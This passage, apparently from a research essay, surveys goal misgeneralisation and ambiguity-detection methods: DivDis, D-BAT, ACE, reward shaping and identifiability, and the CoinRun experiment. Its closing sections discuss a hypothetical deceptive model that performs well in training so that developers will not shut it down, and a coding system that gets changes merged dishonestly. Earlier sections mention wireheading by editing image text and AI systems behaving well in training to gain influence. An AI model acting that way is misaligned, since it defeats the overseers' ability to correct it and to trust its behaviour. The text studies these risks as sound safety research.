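The most detailed independent criticism of DivDis and D-BAT predates ACE. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, define the spurious ratio of a dataset as the proportion of inputs on which a spurious hypothesis h gives the same answer as the true labelling h\*:

r = P[h(x) = h\*(x)]

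A spurious ratio of 1 means the spurious correlation is complete. At 0.5 the data is balanced, and if the two labels are equally common, the spurious feature doesn't help predict the correct one. At 0 the data is inversely correlated, so the spurious hypothesis is always wrong. With only two concepts, the spurious ratio is 1 minus the mix rate.

Benoit and colleagues first studied points on a square, where the methods' solutions are easy to calculate. In the tank example, a point's horizontal position would represent the type of tank and its vertical position the brightness. The labelled points come from two opposite corners, so a vertical line and a horizontal line separate them equally well. The first classifier uses brightness. The researchers worked out what the second would learn under D-BAT and under a version of DivDis that, like D-BAT, trains its classifiers in sequence.

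If all the unlabelled points come from the other two corners, the spurious ratio is 0. D-BAT finds the correct dividing line, since tank type disagrees with brightness on every unlabelled point. DivDis favours disagreement on only half of them, and chooses a diagonal line 45 degrees from the correct one. If the unlabelled points cover the whole square, the ratio is 0.5 and DivDis finds the correct line, but D-BAT learns brightness with the answers reversed and gets every labelled point wrong. As the ratio rises from 0 to 0.5, the DivDis line turns gradually towards the correct one, but at 0.25 it is still about 34 degrees off.

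The same pattern appeared with real images. On the digit-and-photograph task, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the unlabelled data moved away from a method's preferred ratio. Changing the weight of the disagreement penalty didn't compensate for this. The effect was smaller on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour and the spurious feature was gender:

| Unlabelled data | Spurious ratio | D-BAT accuracy | Sequential DivDis accuracy |
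|---|---|---|---|
| Inversely correlated | 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Fully correlated | 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

On this more realistic dataset, having some unlabelled images that separate the features mattered more than having them in exactly the right proportion. When hair colour and gender were fully correlated, both methods lost about ten points, because requiring classifiers to disagree on such images can't separate the two features. ACE makes it less important to match the method to the right ratio, but it still needs some images in which the features conflict.

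### Architecture and the number of hypotheses

Results also depended heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining (its earlier training on other data). Benoit and colleagues tried several combinations on Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in different styles. The best combination beat the second best by 10 to 20 points, but no combination was best on both datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, didn't reliably predict which combinations would do well.

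The right architecture can even depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two spurious hypotheses that both matched every training label. A multilayer perceptron, which is a simple network, tends to learn the first, and ResNet18, an image network, tends to learn the second. When the unlabelled data contradicted the first hypothesis and was balanced for the second, D-BAT achieved 89.2% accuracy with the perceptron and 56.7% with ResNet18. When they reversed the hypotheses' roles in the unlabelled data and kept the training data the same, the perceptron's accuracy fell to 55.4% and ResNet18's rose to 77.0%. D-BAT succeeded only when the unlabelled data contradicted the hypothesis its first network had learned.

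Producing more hypotheses did not solve these problems in Benoit and colleagues' tests. They took the second-best network for DivDis on Waterbirds and increased the number of hypotheses, or heads, from two to five. The best head's worst-group accuracy went from 49.4% to 48.4% for DivDis and stayed at 57.1% throughout for D-BAT. DivDis got worse with as many as 64 heads.

Variety alone isn't enough, because hypotheses can be very different from one another without any of them doing better than chance. Four unlabelled photographs, for example, can be labelled as Soviet or American in 16 ways. Whatever the correct labelling is, there are seven others that each get at most two photographs right, and no two of the seven agree on more than two. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version using error-correcting codes. With 1,024 photographs, there can be 2,047 such hypotheses. A flexible enough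 network could fit any of them along with the labelled data. When diversification works, it is because networks find some hypotheses much more easily than others, and the intended one is among the easy ones.

Lee and colleagues found that more heads helped when there were more features to discover. They combined a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image, with each part perfectly correlated with the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. The best accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photograph, the most complex feature, was still only 53.4%, compared with 68.7% for a network trained on that feature directly. Extra heads can therefore find more features that are fairly easy to learn, but may still miss a difficult one.

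### What these methods need

Diversification methods need unlabelled examples in which the intended and spurious features predict different labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that compare labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals. If the spurious correlation doesn't vary between environments, these methods may not be able to identify the reliable features even with unlimited data. A few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

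Examples where the features conflict also have to be reasonably common. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE on batches of 64 unlabelled images and tested mix rates no lower than 10%. At 10%, a batch contains about six conflicts on average. At 0.1%, about 15 out of 16 batches would contain none, and any disagreement that ACE's training encouraged in those batches would not reflect a real conflict.

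The number of hypotheses also has to stay small. Most of the experiments use two, and researchers usually know in advance which two features the heads should find. ACE considers every combination of answers in which at least two heads disagree. For yes-or-no labels, two heads have 2 such combinations, four have 14, and ten have 1,022. The unlabelled data would need examples of each combination for which the user sets a bound above zero.

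Finally, someone has to be able to choose the right hypothesis. Lee and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen labels are enough to identify the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, if its error rate is lower than the next best by Δ:

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

For two heads and 95% confidence, 36 labels are enough if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, but the formula gives about 88,000 if they differ by only one point. Asking only about inputs on which the heads disagree can reduce the number to a handful, provided that the person's answers are correct. In much of the evidence, however, no person makes the choice. Benoit and colleagues assume that an oracle always picks the best hypothesis, and Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to match heads to concepts. Their results measure whether the intended classifier is among the candidates, not whether anyone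 could recognise it.

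## What it means for a goal to be ambiguous

People call a goal ambiguous in three situations. The training data may fit several reward functions, the designers may not have decided what they want, or training may have produced an agent that could be pursuing any of several goals. Each situation can arise without the other two. Methods such as DivDis and ACE deal only with ambiguity in the training data.

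Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, imagine a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is always in that corner during training. The training scores then fit both "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner", so the data is ambiguous. The designers still know that they want the mouse to reach the cheese. The mouse's goal can also be clear, because a programmer could write its search routine by hand so that it heads for the cheese wherever it is.

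Suppose the designers haven't decided whether the mouse may take cheese that belongs to another mouse. They hire a contractor to score every kind of maze, and the contractor always approves of taking the other mouse's cheese. The scores fit only one rule, and a program that looks up the scores will follow that rule. The designers still have to decide whether they want the rule, and they can't settle that by analyzing the data.

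*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which only the agent's goal is in doubt. In a simple game, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. The researchers trained an agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. The designers knew what they wanted, and the training rewards showed that shields had no value of their own. But an agent that valued shields for their own sake also did well in short episodes, so training did little to prevent the agent from learning that goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, didn't have this problem.

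### When training cannot separate two goals

Friedl and colleagues define ambiguity between goals in terms of behaviour. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. It is optimal for a goal if no other policy does better by that goal on average. For a training objective U and a rival objective Ũ, the definitions are:

- A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and Ũ if they have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution.
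- Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under at least one possible distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.
- An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it is optimal for U under every training distribution, but under new ones it is optimal for some Ũ and does very badly by U.

If a mouse is trained in an environment where the cheese is always in the corner, the environment is ambiguous between the goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". The two goals diverge substantially if the cheese could later be somewhere else. A mouse that then runs expertly to an empty corner has misgeneralised, while one that gets stuck against a wall is incompetent.

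Friedl and colleagues' Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is optimal for a goal U in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises. To prove this, they consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. This agent is also optimal for U in training, since the environment is ambiguous, so the strategy may output it. But it does very badly by U somewhere outside training, because the goals diverge. They later apply the lemma to agents that learn to tell evaluators what the evaluators already believe.

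The proof requires only that every policy optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U in training, which is weaker than ambiguity because the reverse need not hold. Suppose two routes to the cheese are equally short and a rival goal favours the one along the left wall. The two goals have different sets of optimal policies, so the environment isn't ambiguous by Friedl and colleagues' definition. Yet training would never penalise a mouse for taking the left-hand route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this weaker condition and also allow for imperfect training. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training mazes distinguish the goals, a mouse that always pursues the wrong goal can come within 0.01 of the best possible average score.

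The main weakness of Lemma 1 is that it covers only what training "may" do, without giving a probability. Its premise also nearly contains its conclusion, because the misgeneralising agent is already among those that the strategy may output. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Their example of a strategy that is not indifferent continues training until the agent passes a capability threshold. This can separate a capable agent from an incapable one, but not two agents that do equally well in training and have different goals. Whether the lemma describes a real danger therefore depends on which goals training tends to produce when several fit equally well.

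### What training favours

Neural networks favour some hypotheses over others, as research on simplicity bias in classifiers shows. For goals, several influences may conflict. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses AI systems that behave well in training to gain influence they could later use for some long-term goal. A huge number of long-term goals would produce this behaviour, which is a reason to expect training to produce an AI with one of them. But such an AI has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal, and training may favour systems that skip this reasoning because they are faster. The intended goal may also have an advantage if developers make it prominent in the training material. The essay has no formula for weighing these influences, and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that an AI's own reflection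 may matter more than any of them.

Experiments with language models show that earlier training can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of the desired behaviour. In a toy example, one model's documents explained a set of cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, while another's explained them by loyalty to America. Both models then trained on the same conversations about cheese, and each generalised according to the value in its own documents.

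In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is. In an invented world, a language model assigns trading voyages to crews. It can follow a charter, which favours crews that have had fewer voyages and never mentions cost, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both on 8,192 examples in which the two goals select the same crew. In later tests where the goals conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised profit 92% of the time.

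The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite goal, and repeated the fine-tuning. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second maximised profit only 46% of the time. In conversation, though, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its goals wouldn't have revealed the change. The effect of the charter documents also depended on the training method. In a separate model, they raised charter-following by 34% when fine-tuning used demonstrations, but by only 8% when it used rewards and the model answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* likewise reports that the effects of such documents tend to disappear after a model is trained to reason.

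So training makes some goals more likely than others, but which ones depends on details that developers could easily overlook. As long as they can't predict the result, they can't rule out the misgeneralising agent in Lemma 1. The same sensitivity is encouraging for methods based on asking questions. If 164 examples can reverse a model's behaviour, a few hundred correct answers about situations that distinguish between the goals may be enough to correct it. This is only suggestive, since Baines and colleagues studied one simple invented world and mostly ran each condition once.

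### Reward functions that differ without disagreeing

A reward function is identifiable from a type of data if enough of that data would determine it uniquely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many common types of data, even in unlimited amounts, identify a reward function only partially. This is often harmless, because very different reward functions can make exactly the same actions optimal.

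For example, a delivery robot might have three possible states: at the depot, at the shop and in the garage. It starts at the depot and finishes in the garage. Driving there directly earns a reward of 5. Going to the shop first earns 0 on the first step and 10 on the second, when the robot reaches the garage. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. The direct route is worth 5 and the route through the shop is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot should go to the shop first.

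Potential-based shaping changes these rewards without changing the best route. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let the potentials be 3 for the depot, −10 for the shop and 0 for the garage:

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to garage | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 2 |
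| Depot to shop | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 3 = −12 | −12 |
| Shop to garage | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 20 |

The robot should still go to the shop, even though that now seems like a terrible first move. The route through the shop is worth −12 + 0.9 × 20 = 6, while the direct route is worth 2. Both values have fallen by 3, so the shop route is still better.

The values fall equally because the potential of each state along the way cancels out. Shaping adds it on arrival and subtracts it on departure, with the same discount. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula for a route from s₀ to s_T, where G is the original total and G′ is the new one:

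G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The garage has a potential of 0, so shaping lowers every route's total by 3, the depot's potential. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a state's potential as a "credit" that every policy loses when it starts there. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual moves around a loop may earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can increase its total by looping, so the robot can't gain from driving in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. So even if a road were blocked or added, the original and shaped rewards would have the same optimal routes.

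A system that looked for goal ambiguity by comparing rewards one move at a time would find a gap of 12 points for driving to the shop. It might then ask a person which reward was right, even though the answer wouldn't change what the robot should do. Infinitely many pairs of reward functions differ in this way, so the system needs to compare the actions that are best under each function.

Skalse and colleagues state the general test. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the result that the designers want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. If R\* is the true reward function, the ambiguity is harmless when

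f(R) = f(R\*) implies g(R) = g(R\*)

for every R. In other words, every reward function that fits the data also gives the right result.

### An ambiguity that matters after a shift

Now suppose the robot carries fragile parcels, half of which break on the way. It can make a delivery or stay at the depot, which is worth 4. The intended reward function values intact parcels, while a rival values broken ones:

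| Reward function | Intact parcel | Broken parcel | Average in training, 50% intact | Average later, 90% intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Rival | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Delivering is the best action in training under both functions. After better packaging raises the share of intact parcels to 90%, delivering is still best under the intended function, but staying at the depot is best under the rival. Demonstrations of the best action in training couldn't have distinguished the two functions, and neither could the average value of each action.

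Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of disagreement has no limit. Rewards of −126.25 for an intact parcel and 136.25 for a broken one also average 5 in training, but average −100 under the new conditions. For any average someone chooses for the new conditions, some pair of rewards produces it and still fits the training averages. If conditions change for enough actions, data of this type essentially does not constrain the learned reward function in the new environment.

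Other data can remove this ambiguity, such as a person's comparison of a delivery that ends with an intact parcel to one that ends with a broken parcel. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward for every move that is possible in training. The proof assumes unlimited data and a person who makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. In a standard model of such a person, they pick the better option 73% of the time when it is worth one point more, and 88% of the time when it is worth two points more. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how much better one option is, whereas the choices of someone who never erred would show only which option is better. Even these comparisons do not determine the reward for moves that were impossible in training, such as reaching cheese outside the corner.

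### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Developers might try to work out a trained agent's goal by watching it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that its future actions can remain uncertain even when its goal is known. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of recovery. It has learned exactly how well each treatment works in training, where blood pressure also varies between patients. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models of the disease that predict the same training data but different effects of this change:

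| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that relies on model 1 will choose treatment B for the new patients, and one that relies on model 2 will choose treatment A, even though both have the same goal and behaved the same way in training. A surprising action after a distribution shift is therefore not conclusive evidence of a wrong goal, because the agent may have the right goal but different beliefs about the world.

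Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned its own idea of health. When the intended measure indicates a good outcome, the outcome also satisfies the AI's idea of health at least 90% of the time. An observer who knows this can infer something about how strongly the AI might prefer one treatment over the other, but less than if the AI's goal were known. An observer who doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the intended measure can't infer anything about its preferences in the new situation from its training behaviour. However, observing an agent in several different environments narrows the range of possible models.

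### From classifiers to reward functions

The case for using ambiguity detection on goals is that a reward function maps situations to scores, much as a classifier maps photographs to labels. A two-label classifier could score outcomes as good or bad, and the mathematics of KWIK, DivDis and ACE doesn't require the inputs to be photographs. For example, two heads could learn from scored mazes in which the cheese is always in the corner, and train to disagree on unscored mazes in which it is elsewhere. A person could then score one of those mazes to show which head was right.

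This is a good argument when the data is ambiguous, the designers know what they want, and someone can supply suitable new mazes. The result is a better reward function, but an agent may still fail to pursue it, as happened with the agent that kept collecting shields. Three differences between goals and classifications also make the reward function itself harder to get right.

People judge goals by their long-run consequences, whereas each photograph has its own correct label. Small errors in a reward function can add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that gets 0.01 too much reward at every step gets 1 point too much in total, which may be enough to make it look better than the intended policy. With reward shaping, however, large differences at individual steps can cancel out. A person may therefore have to compare long sequences of events, which is much harder than recognising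 a tank in a photograph.

An agent's actions also affect which situations arise. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its rewards, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it became skilled, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and its rewards stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In versions where a forest without trees couldn't grow back, it never recovered. The agent's own success caused this distribution shift. DivDis and ACE need unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which didn't exist here until the agent pursued a particular goal well enough to produce them.

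Finally, optimisation can exploit even rare errors in a reward function. Suppose a learned reward function scores 9,990 of 10,000 possible plans correctly but rates the other ten, all disastrous, above every good plan. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan would always choose a disastrous one, but a detector that checked a random sample of 100 plans would miss all ten about 90% of the time. The detector would do better to check the plans that each rival reward function scores highest.

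Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar search during training. An adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes where the cheese is away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. This training therefore favors the goal of reaching the cheese over the goal of reaching the corner. They prove that a mouse that does nearly as well as possible against a perfect adversary will also do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of the available mazes. However, the proof assumes that the designers can train the mouse in mazes that distinguish the two goals and reward it correctly there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the true goal as underspecified there.

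## A test on a learned goal: the CoinRun experiment

The developers of ACE, the diversification method that requires disagreement on only part of the data, have also applied it to an agent's reward function. This is probably the most direct test of ambiguity detection on a goal. They began with a simpler problem, a set of images whose labels could also serve as rewards.

### Faces marked "happy" and "sad"

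Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, released a benchmark called HappyFaces. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* explains that a learner has to produce two classifiers from this data, one for the expression and one for the word. A person can then choose between the classifiers by labelling a single image in which the expression and the word conflict.

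In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong described the images as a toy model of wireheading, which means getting a reward by tampering with the signal meant to indicate success. Suppose an AI system is rewarded for happy images and later becomes able to edit the text on them. Writing "HAPPY" over sad faces would earn it more reward if its reward function depends on the word, but not if it depends on the expression. The labelled images fit both goals equally well, though, and the designers might have wanted a system that reads text, in which case the expression would be the spurious feature.

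Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when the word and the expression conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled images. The effective baseline is 75%, which a learner would score if its two classifiers both relied on the word. One classifier would always be right, and the other would be right on half of the evenly balanced test images.

A commenter on the HappyFaces benchmark objected that the task looks more like clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups. A program could sort the images into four groups, find the two that match the labelled examples, and get the two classifiers by assigning the other two groups to "happy" and "sad" in both possible ways. The commenter added that if this simple approach failed, a learner would probably need more than two classifiers to cover every way the features might separate.

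Armstrong accepts that the number two comes from human judgement. In his example, an image of two zeros, one above the other, is labelled "0", and a similar image of two ones is labelled "1". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are really hundreds of features. If the unlabelled images pair a zero with a one, the learner will separate the top digit from the bottom. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it will separate those halves. Whoever collects the unlabelled data therefore influences which rival goals the learner can find.

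### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. They were still good at avoiding obstacles, but they appeared to have learned the wrong goal.

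The two parts of each agent learned different wrong goals from the same rewards, and both goals fitted the training levels. The actor, which chose the actions, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimated future rewards, learned to value reaching the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the actor had also learned to seek the wall, Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimates were highest just before it passed through.

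### One choice between two images

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used ACE to look for the intended goal in five steps:

1. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right. It received no rewards, and the researchers saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level.
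3. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded examples from training and produced two reward hypotheses. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. Each example consisted of two successive images, which showed how things were moving, and a grey bar that indicated the agent's action.
4. A person could then compare two images, one that scored highly under each hypothesis, and choose the one that showed the intended goal.
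5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward function. It still received no real rewards.

They also trained a "prudent" agent to maximise the average of the two hypotheses, without any human choice. For comparison, they used a simple program that moved or jumped right at random. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins:

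| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Agent that averages both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline does so well because the coin is often on the way. The standard agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Shah and colleagues checked for accidental success in their own version of CoinRun by making the coin invisible. An agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible, so it was probably hitting most of the coins by chance.

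The agent trained on the chosen hypothesis behaved differently from the standard agent. In one level, both jumped over the coin, but the retrained agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The additional training that changed the goal was only 0.05% as long as the original training.

With 50,000 test levels, the sampling error in each percentage is only about 0.2 points, so chance in the choice of levels can't explain the differences. It is less clear how much another training run would change the results, because Armstrong and colleagues give a single rate for each agent. They correctly describe the ACE agent's improvement over the baseline as more than four times the standard agent's. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels, compared with 40.87% for the standard agent, so ACE and the human choice removed a little under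 a third of the failures.

Two more comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. Training an agent with real rewards on the new levels would show how many of the remaining failures came from errors in the reward hypothesis and how many from a lack of skill. Training the standard agent for another 100,000 steps on those levels, with "go right" as its reward, would separate the effect of the new goal from that of extra practice.

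### Pursuing both goals without asking

The prudent agent is useful when nobody is available to answer. If R₀ is the reward for reaching the right-hand end and R₁ is the reward for getting the coin, it maximises

R = ½R₀ + ½R₁

Suppose each of the two hypotheses gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent rewarded with their average gets 0.5 for achieving only one of the goals and 1 for achieving both. Unlike the standard agent, it therefore has a reason to seek the coin.

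Averaging works here because the goals are compatible. If R₁ were the exact opposite of R₀, every plan would average zero and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over another. Even when a compromise is possible, averaging may not select it. Suppose one plan scores 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, while a second plan scores 0.45 under both. The first plan has the higher average, although it completely fails one goal.

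In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores instead. This would favour the second plan, because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero. He called such combinations a placeholder for a fuller method, and agreed that they don't really work for values that are strictly opposed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a person's bank balance. One hypothesis might be that the person always wants a high balance, and another that they want a high balance until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong said he would ignore the second hypothesis unless something in the person's behaviour supports it. This seems sensible, but the system would then need to judge which hypotheses are plausible before it could combine them safely.

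### Simpler remedies and other agents

A small change to the training levels can also prevent the problem in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agents learned to get coins anywhere, even though no training level had a coin in the left or middle. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation became much less common when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a training set the size of Armstrong and colleagues', 2% would be 2,000 levels.

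These remedies need correct rewards on the altered levels, as does the adversarial training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used. ACE needed only 50 unrewarded levels and one human choice. That would be an advantage in a task where rewards are hard to provide or unavailable, but it matters less in CoinRun, because the game can reward the agent automatically wherever the coin is. Small variations in the levels aren't always enough. In a maze where the goal had always been in the top-right corner, Langosco and colleagues randomised its position within a gradually larger region around the corner. The agents still relied partly on location until that region was quite large.

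An agent could also ask for help when it is unsure what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using a CoinRun agent that had learned to go right. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, supplied the action whenever the first one asked. Asking always improved the results, but the first agent asked mostly after reaching the right-hand wall and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. A detector for unusual images did only about as well as random asking.

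To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first, which saw the game images, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which saw only the agent's internal representation of those images, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers suggest that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. If so, the agent could not have been unsure whether the coin mattered. ACE built rival reward hypotheses from the images and the training rewards, so it did not depend on the agent's uncertainty.

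In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn across more than 100 training sequences. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. But colour mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Results like these could help developers predict rival goals, but neither experiment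 tested whether a system can find those goals and ask about them.

No independent group seems to have repeated the ACE experiment or extended it to other agents. Doing so would have been difficult in 2023, because Armstrong and colleagues described ACE as proprietary and didn't explain how it produced the hypotheses. Daniels and colleagues published the algorithm in 2025, with a patent pending, but their paper deals with image and text classifiers. Other researchers can now try that version on CoinRun, although it may differ from the one in the original experiment.

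### The conditions that CoinRun met

The experiment shows that a diversification method can find the intended reward function in at least one game. CoinRun met all the main conditions that make these methods work for classifiers. Situations that distinguished between possible goals were common, because the coin was in a random place in every new level. The researchers had these levels before they needed the agent to act correctly, and exploring them was harmless.

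There were only two hypotheses to choose between, including the intended one. ACE didn't have to separate "go right" from "touch the end wall", because both lead to the same place in an ordinary level. Telling them apart would have required levels such as the ones with a permeable wall, which someone would have had to think of first.

The human choice was also very easy, since anyone who knows that the aim is to get the coin can pick the right image at a glance. Armstrong and colleagues describe what a person would choose but don't report a study of whether people choose correctly. Finally, the new levels changed where the coin was but not what counted as a coin, so it was clear how the intended goal applied to them.

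## Goals that differ only in rare, high-stakes situations

In CoinRun, moving the coin was enough to show that an agent had learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which developers have no such test. They imagine two highly capable AI systems trained for the same task. The intended model does the task as its designers meant. The deceptive model has a different goal, but it knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly, and then it couldn't achieve that goal. It therefore does the task well for as long as they can correct it. The two behave identically throughout training, even if the reward function is correct, so good results don't show which one the developers have produced.

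In a more concrete example, a system writes changes to software, and programmers choose whether to merge them. The designers want useful changes, but the system learns the goal of getting its changes merged. At first, writing useful code is the best way to do that. The two goals lead to different actions only once the system can get approvals dishonestly without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues consider the details quite implausible but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out a similar outcome.

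If a mouse has learned to run to a particular corner instead of to the cheese, developers can detect this by moving the cheese. A deceptive mouse would pass this test, because it would deliberately fetch the cheese wherever they put it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) concludes only that training could produce either kind of model, and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

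### Why disagreement methods might give no warning

For methods such as DivDis and ACE, the thought experiment suggests the following argument:

1. These methods choose between rival goals by using situations in which the goals give different verdicts.
2. The data available before deployment contains no such situations.
3. The first one to occur in deployment may cause irreversible harm.
4. The methods therefore give no warning in the cases where a wrong goal matters most.

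Premise 1 follows from how the methods work. Developers might still prefer the simpler of two goals that fit all the data, but they would be guessing what people meant.

Premise 2 depends on how rare the distinguishing situations are. Suppose they make up one episode in a million, and that episodes are independent. The probability that N episodes include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

Suppose two goals lead to different behavior in only one of every million episodes. If developers sample 100,000 episodes, the chance that at least one reveals the difference is about 9.5%. They would need about 3 million episodes to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a deployed system that handled ten million episodes a day would encounter about ten such situations every day.

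Even 3 million episodes might not be enough for ACE, because only about one in 15,600 of its batches of 64 would contain a situation in which the goals differ.

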